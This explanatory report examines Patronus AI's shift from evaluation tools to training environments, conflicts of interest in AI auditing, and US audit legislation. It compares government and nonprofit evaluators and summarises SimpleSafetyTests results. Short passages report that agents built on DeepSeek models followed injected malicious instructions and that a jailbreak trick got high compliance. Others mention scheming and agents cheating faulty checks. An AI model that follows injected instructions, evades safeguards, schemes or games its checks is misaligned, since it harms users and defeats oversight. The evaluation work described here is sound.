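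In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Other Scale AI staff moved to Meta too, some to its safety and evaluation teams. SemiAnalysis reports that several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale AI because they didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most. Scale AI kept some data contracts and continued to produce evaluations. It has also turned towards training environments, according to *The Future of Reinforcement Learning Environments in AI Development*, an unsigned summary of the market.

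The labs reportedly objected over secrecy. An order for training material reveals what a lab's next model is bad at, which a rival would like to know. Patronus AI holds the same kind of information about customers who compete with one another. No frontier lab is among its named investors, which now gives it an advantage over Scale AI. However, its Series B also included what Patronus AI called "AI leaders across the labs and neolabs". They are unnamed, and their employers' competitors may want to know who they are.

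### The claims of June 2026

Much of the good news about Patronus AI's new business came from people with a stake in it. Glenn Solomon of Notable Capital, one of its investors, said that virtually every frontier lab was a customer, according to The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026). In its own release, Patronus AI made the more cautious claim that it worked with "the majority" of the leading labs and hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. That would still be impressive for a company less than three years old, but a lab that has bought one small trial also counts as a customer.

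In the June release, Patronus AI also claimed that revenue had grown more than fifteenfold "over the past year", about the same growth as it had reported in December 2025. Revenue may have risen this much in two overlapping periods, or the company may have reused an old figure. Solomon and Cahana (2026), in *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do*, credited Patronus AI with a 2.1-billion-parameter model that beat models four times its size, but the model in Deshpande's paper that fits this description has 8 billion parameters.

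Patronus AI has well-funded rivals in training environments, contrary to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026), which described a niche with few obvious rivals. Three months before that article, Fortune (2026) had reported that Deeptune raised $43 million to simulate the work of accountants, support staff and engineers in programs such as Slack and Salesforce, which is very close to what Patronus AI offers. Mercor builds both tests and environments with lawyers, doctors and other experts, and in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* it describes itself as the main supplier of agent data to the leading labs. The unsigned market summary values Mercor at $10 billion and puts the annual revenue of Surge AI, which has its own environments division, at more than $1 billion; Patronus AI has raised $70 million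 in total.

The Next Web distinguished Patronus AI from Mercor and Surge AI because Patronus AI judges agents without a human in the loop. Mechanize predicts in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that labs will turn away from automatically generated tasks towards ones that full-time experts have spent months developing. Mechanize sells that kind of work, but its argument is a serious challenge to Generative Simulators. If computing time is expensive, a lab that trains an agent on a cheap task that teaches it something false wastes more money than it saves. The Digital World Model's score on GlobeBench supports Mechanize's argument, while Deshpande's training results count against it, though only for agents of up to 7 billion parameters. Patronus AI's home page now describes its staff as researchers and "domain experts", so the company may be moving towards a mixture of automatic generation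 and expert work.

Kannappan names the labs' internal teams as competition, which is a more convincing answer than SiliconANGLE's. Labs outsource some of the work because copying websites is slow and routine, as SemiAnalysis notes. Kannappan also told VentureBeat that no single company could easily cover every field from finance to healthcare. But the labs have the engineers and models to do this work themselves, and they can start from ready-made frameworks such as NVIDIA's NeMo Gym and Microsoft's Agent Lightning.

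Suppliers of training environments have few potential buyers, so a lost customer is hard to replace. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, identifies Anthropic as apparently the largest customer for coding and computer-use environments, spending tens of millions of dollars a year. A supplier could therefore sell to nearly every frontier lab and still depend on one or two of them for most of its income.

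### Selling training material and judging models

Patronus AI sells labs environments for training their agents, and it publishes tests that rank the labs' models. This gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing its customers, but also a reason to publish tests that agents fail, because the failures help advertise its training environments. A customer's agent might also do well on a test because it had practised in a similar environment, so the score would partly reflect what the lab had bought.

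The best reply is that an evaluator's interests matter less when anyone can check its work. Saban and colleagues released the GlobeBench tasks, every model's answers and the grading software, so sceptics can recalculate the scores. They also ranked their employer's main new product second from last, which is hard to explain if the company skews its tests to help sales. Labs also want accurate checks, because faulty ones teach their agents to cheat. Solomon praised Patronus AI for spotting such hacks, and a supplier that missed them would probably lose its contracts.

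This reply works well for a lab that privately wants to know what is wrong with its agent, but less well for a bank or regulator deciding whether to trust that agent. Publishing a test lets outsiders check it but also lets labs train on it, as they reportedly do with FinanceBench. Scale AI's private leaderboards avoided that problem, but outsiders had to trust Scale AI. A lab that pays for a private test can usually decide whether anyone else sees the result.

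Third-party evaluation normally means testing by an organization that neither built nor deploys the system. A company that supplied environments to train an agent has helped build it. Patronus AI could still credibly evaluate models it had not helped train, but it would have to disclose which labs had bought which environments, the details its customers most want to keep secret.

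## Independent assurance and testing by governments and nonprofits

The best-known outside tests of frontier models come from government institutes and nonprofits, while Patronus AI sells training environments to AI labs. Three years earlier, in October 2023, a month after the company launched, some of its early users were calling it the "Moody's of AI", after the agency that rates borrowers. BigDATAwire's *AI Needs a Third-Party Benchmark. Will It Be Patronus AI?* suggested that it might become the neutral evaluator the industry lacked.

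### Why a buyer might want an outsider

A bank can't tell from a sales demonstration how often an assistant will quote the wrong year. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applied the idea to AI in a user study with a mix of good systems and lemons. Suppose a good assistant is worth $100,000 a year to the bank, a bad one causes $300,000 of damage, and one in four is bad. The average value of an assistant is then 0.75 × $100,000 − 0.25 × $300,000 = $0, so the bank shouldn't pay for any of them, even though three out of four are worth having. If a reliable outsider could identify the bad ones, the bank could pay up to $100,000 a year for any of the others, and honest sellers would gain too.

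The study concluded that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, as long as low-accuracy labels reliably identify the low-quality products. Sellers can't be expected to provide such labels for their own products. Kannappan complained to BigDATAwire that developers called their models state of the art after "cherry picking a few results". Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking. That study found that OpenAI, Meta and Google had privately tested many variants of their models and released only the best scores.

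### Auditor or toolmaker

Patronus AI has sold testing tools, not audits. Its customers do their own testing and decide who sees the results. An auditor, which Moody's resembles much more closely, examines a company and reports to other people who rely on the verdict. Patronus AI's first customers used its platform to run dozens or hundreds of test cases on a model. AWS's *How Patronus AI helps enterprises boost their confidence in generative AI* presented this as a replacement for in-house quality teams and consultants who graded replies in spreadsheets.

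Patronus AI has also published tests such as FinanceBench and GlobeBench. These are more like ratings because anyone can read the results, but they provide little evidence of whether a particular bank's assistant is safe to rely on.

### Who pays the auditor

Moody's is an awkward model for an independent evaluator. Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s they have earned most of their income from the borrowers they rate. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

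In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues draw a similar warning from the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals, where auditors depended on a few large clients. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and cooling-off periods for staff who move between labs and auditors. They also call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay for audits. Some of the group work for evaluators or an AI insurance company, which stand to gain from more auditing.

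Banning fees that depend on the result is a common safeguard, but it doesn't go far enough because a lab that dislikes a report can hire a more lenient auditor next year. A regulator could instead collect a fee from all the labs and choose the auditors itself. Buyers could also pay, as investors once did, but each would be tempted to wait for another to commission the report.

### Access and in-house testing

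According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the same access to frontier models as ordinary users. That access is enough to check whether an assistant gets Boeing's costs right, but not whether a lab protects its models from theft or has left bad results out of a report. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches the first at best. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the lab, but they consider the third and fourth levels technically infeasible for now.

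A trial in August 2026 made some progress on access. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage founded, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI did not want Google to see the questions, and Google did not want AVERI to see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

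The main finding was that the method kept both the questions and the weights secret during a live test. This partly addresses the problem with FinanceBench, which labs reportedly use for training now that its questions are public. However, the trial used a small model and tested only its replies. A full audit would also cover the lab's security and decision-making.

Firms can also test their own systems. A bank has the filings, the traces and staff who can read a balance sheet, so it may well do this better than an outsider. Labs have even more expertise. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX in response, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. That is a good reason for outsiders to check a lab whose failures could harm the public, but it is less relevant to a bank that only wants to know whether its assistant is good enough for its own analysts.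 Outside testing is most useful when someone other than the tested company has to rely on the result, and Patronus AI's early customers mainly needed to convince themselves.

### What could create demand

| Source of demand | Does it require an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|
| Liability for harm | No |
| Insurance | Only if the insurer asks for one |
| Public procurement | Only if the purchasing body asks for one |
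| EU AI Act | Generally not, though a voluntary code asks for one in some cases |
| California and New York laws | No |
| Illinois law | Yes, annually from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, with a licensed verifier for the largest labs |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, without a licence |

AVERI's supporters hope that the market will create some demand for audits without a law. The Decoder reported that the institute had raised $7.5 million, and that business customers and insurers could push labs towards audits by requiring them. Insurers have a good reason to do so, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues point to a proposed underwriting standard that would give better terms to businesses using audited models. They also want governments to require audits in procurement, particularly in health and defence. Liability gives companies a reason to collect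 evidence that they were careful, but their own test records may be enough.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and its voluntary code of practice also asks for independent external evaluators, with exceptions. Most companies with high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, can assess themselves. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), California, New York and parts of the EU Act rely mainly on developers' own assessments and disclosures. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

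On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. Developers must publish a redacted report, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to use independent verifiers (DLA Piper, 2026).

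None of this creates much demand for what Patronus AI used to sell. The Illinois law concerns catastrophic risks (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), so its auditors won't check a bank's assistant for errors such as quoting the wrong year. The market would also be tiny, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. It also suggests that government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology.

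### The licensing dispute of October 2026

Two proposals for a US federal law would require outside evaluators but differ on who could do the work. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would require large developers to undergo an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

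OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Under that draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a lab could pay evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the result, and that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

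In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. The company later promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

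Bullock objects that under Anthropic's draft, the lab would choose and pay an evaluator that had met no standard. This is more convincing than the reasonable argument that licensing lets whoever runs the government decide who may inspect the labs. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's fear of a hostile administration. Licensing alone wouldn't solve the problems Bullock describes, though. The US government had officially recognised Moody's for decades before the mortgage ratings failed. The FRONTIER Act's rule for revoking licences is therefore at least as important as its rule for granting them.

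Patronus AI would probably struggle to get a licence, because applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and labs are now its main customers. Working as a subcontractor wouldn't help, because subcontractors face the same conflict-of-interest rules. Patronus AI might still sell test sets to a licensed verifier, which would make it a toolmaker again.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Both proposals would override Illinois's audit requirement, so a weak federal law could leave auditors with less reliable demand than they have now.

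### Government and nonprofit evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. METR is a nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer didn't intend.

| | What it tests | For whom | Access | Who pays | What it publishes |
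|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, loss of control | UK government and labs | Some models before release, by agreement | Taxpayers | Research and selected results |
| CAISI | National security risks, foreign models | US government and labs | Some models before release, by agreement; open models | Taxpayers | Selected evaluations |
| METR | Agents' autonomy, labs' risk reports | Public and labs | From public access to confidential documents | Donors | Methods, results and reviews |
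| Apollo Research | Scheming and deception | Labs and public | Some models before release, by agreement | Donors and commercial work | Papers and summaries |
| Patronus AI | Accuracy, agents' skills | Customers | Customers' own systems, public models | Customers and investors | Benchmarks and papers, not customers' results |

In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, against four American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so CAISI could download them and run them on its own computers without the company's permission. In one simulated environment, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model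 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These differences are large, and the models involved are now old. Public funding also doesn't make an evaluator fully neutral. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to beat Chinese ones, so an evaluator from a third country would be a useful check.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks is closer to an audit. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by undermining the people using them. METR, which had access to non-public information, agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits to reach the lowest level of assurance they define.

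All four evaluators still depend on labs' goodwill for early access to closed models. Labs can influence when an evaluation happens and how much of it becomes public, and their reports sometimes don't name the outside evaluators they used.

### SimpleSafetyTests

Patronus AI came closest to the work of the public evaluators in November 2023, when it published a safety test with researchers from Oxford and Bocconi universities. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 requests, half questions and half commands, that a model should refuse in almost any application. They cover five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse.

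The researchers gave the requests to 15 models, once without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and once with one that emphasised safety. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 3,000 replies, and all three agreed on 92% of them. Overall, 20% of the replies were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for some of the models.

| Model | No system prompt | Safety prompt |
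|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% |
| Cohere Command | 10% | 1% |
| Zephyr-β | 36% | 17% |
| Wizard-Mega | 50% | 15% |
| Dolly v2 | 69% | 73% |

The safety prompt usually helped, but it made Dolly v2 slightly worse. Cohere's model gave ten unsafe replies without the prompt. Cohere was one of Patronus AI's launch partners, so Patronus AI was at least willing to publish a poor result for a partner.

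SimpleSafetyTests was a quick first check that any developer could run. Vidgen and colleagues cautioned that a model that fails on its blunt requests is probably unsafe, but one that passes may still respond harmfully to a more sophisticated attack. AISI and CAISI look for those harder attacks and also test whether a model has knowledge or skills that would make its help dangerous.

The researchers also tested five automatic filters on the labelled replies. GPT-4 with a new set of instructions was the most accurate, at 89%, compared with 72% for the widely used Perspective API. Patronus AI's researchers had found, eight months before the company released Lynx, that a general model with good instructions could beat specialised detectors.

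Stanford University later included SimpleSafetyTests in its HELM Safety leaderboard, and Vidgen led the paper on an early version of the MLCommons safety benchmark, the forerunner of the test AVERI used on Gemini. There appears to be no documented case of AISI, CAISI or any other public body using SimpleSafetyTests or Patronus AI's other tools and data. Patronus AI also does not appear to have a testing agreement with the US government like the one Scale AI signed in 2025.
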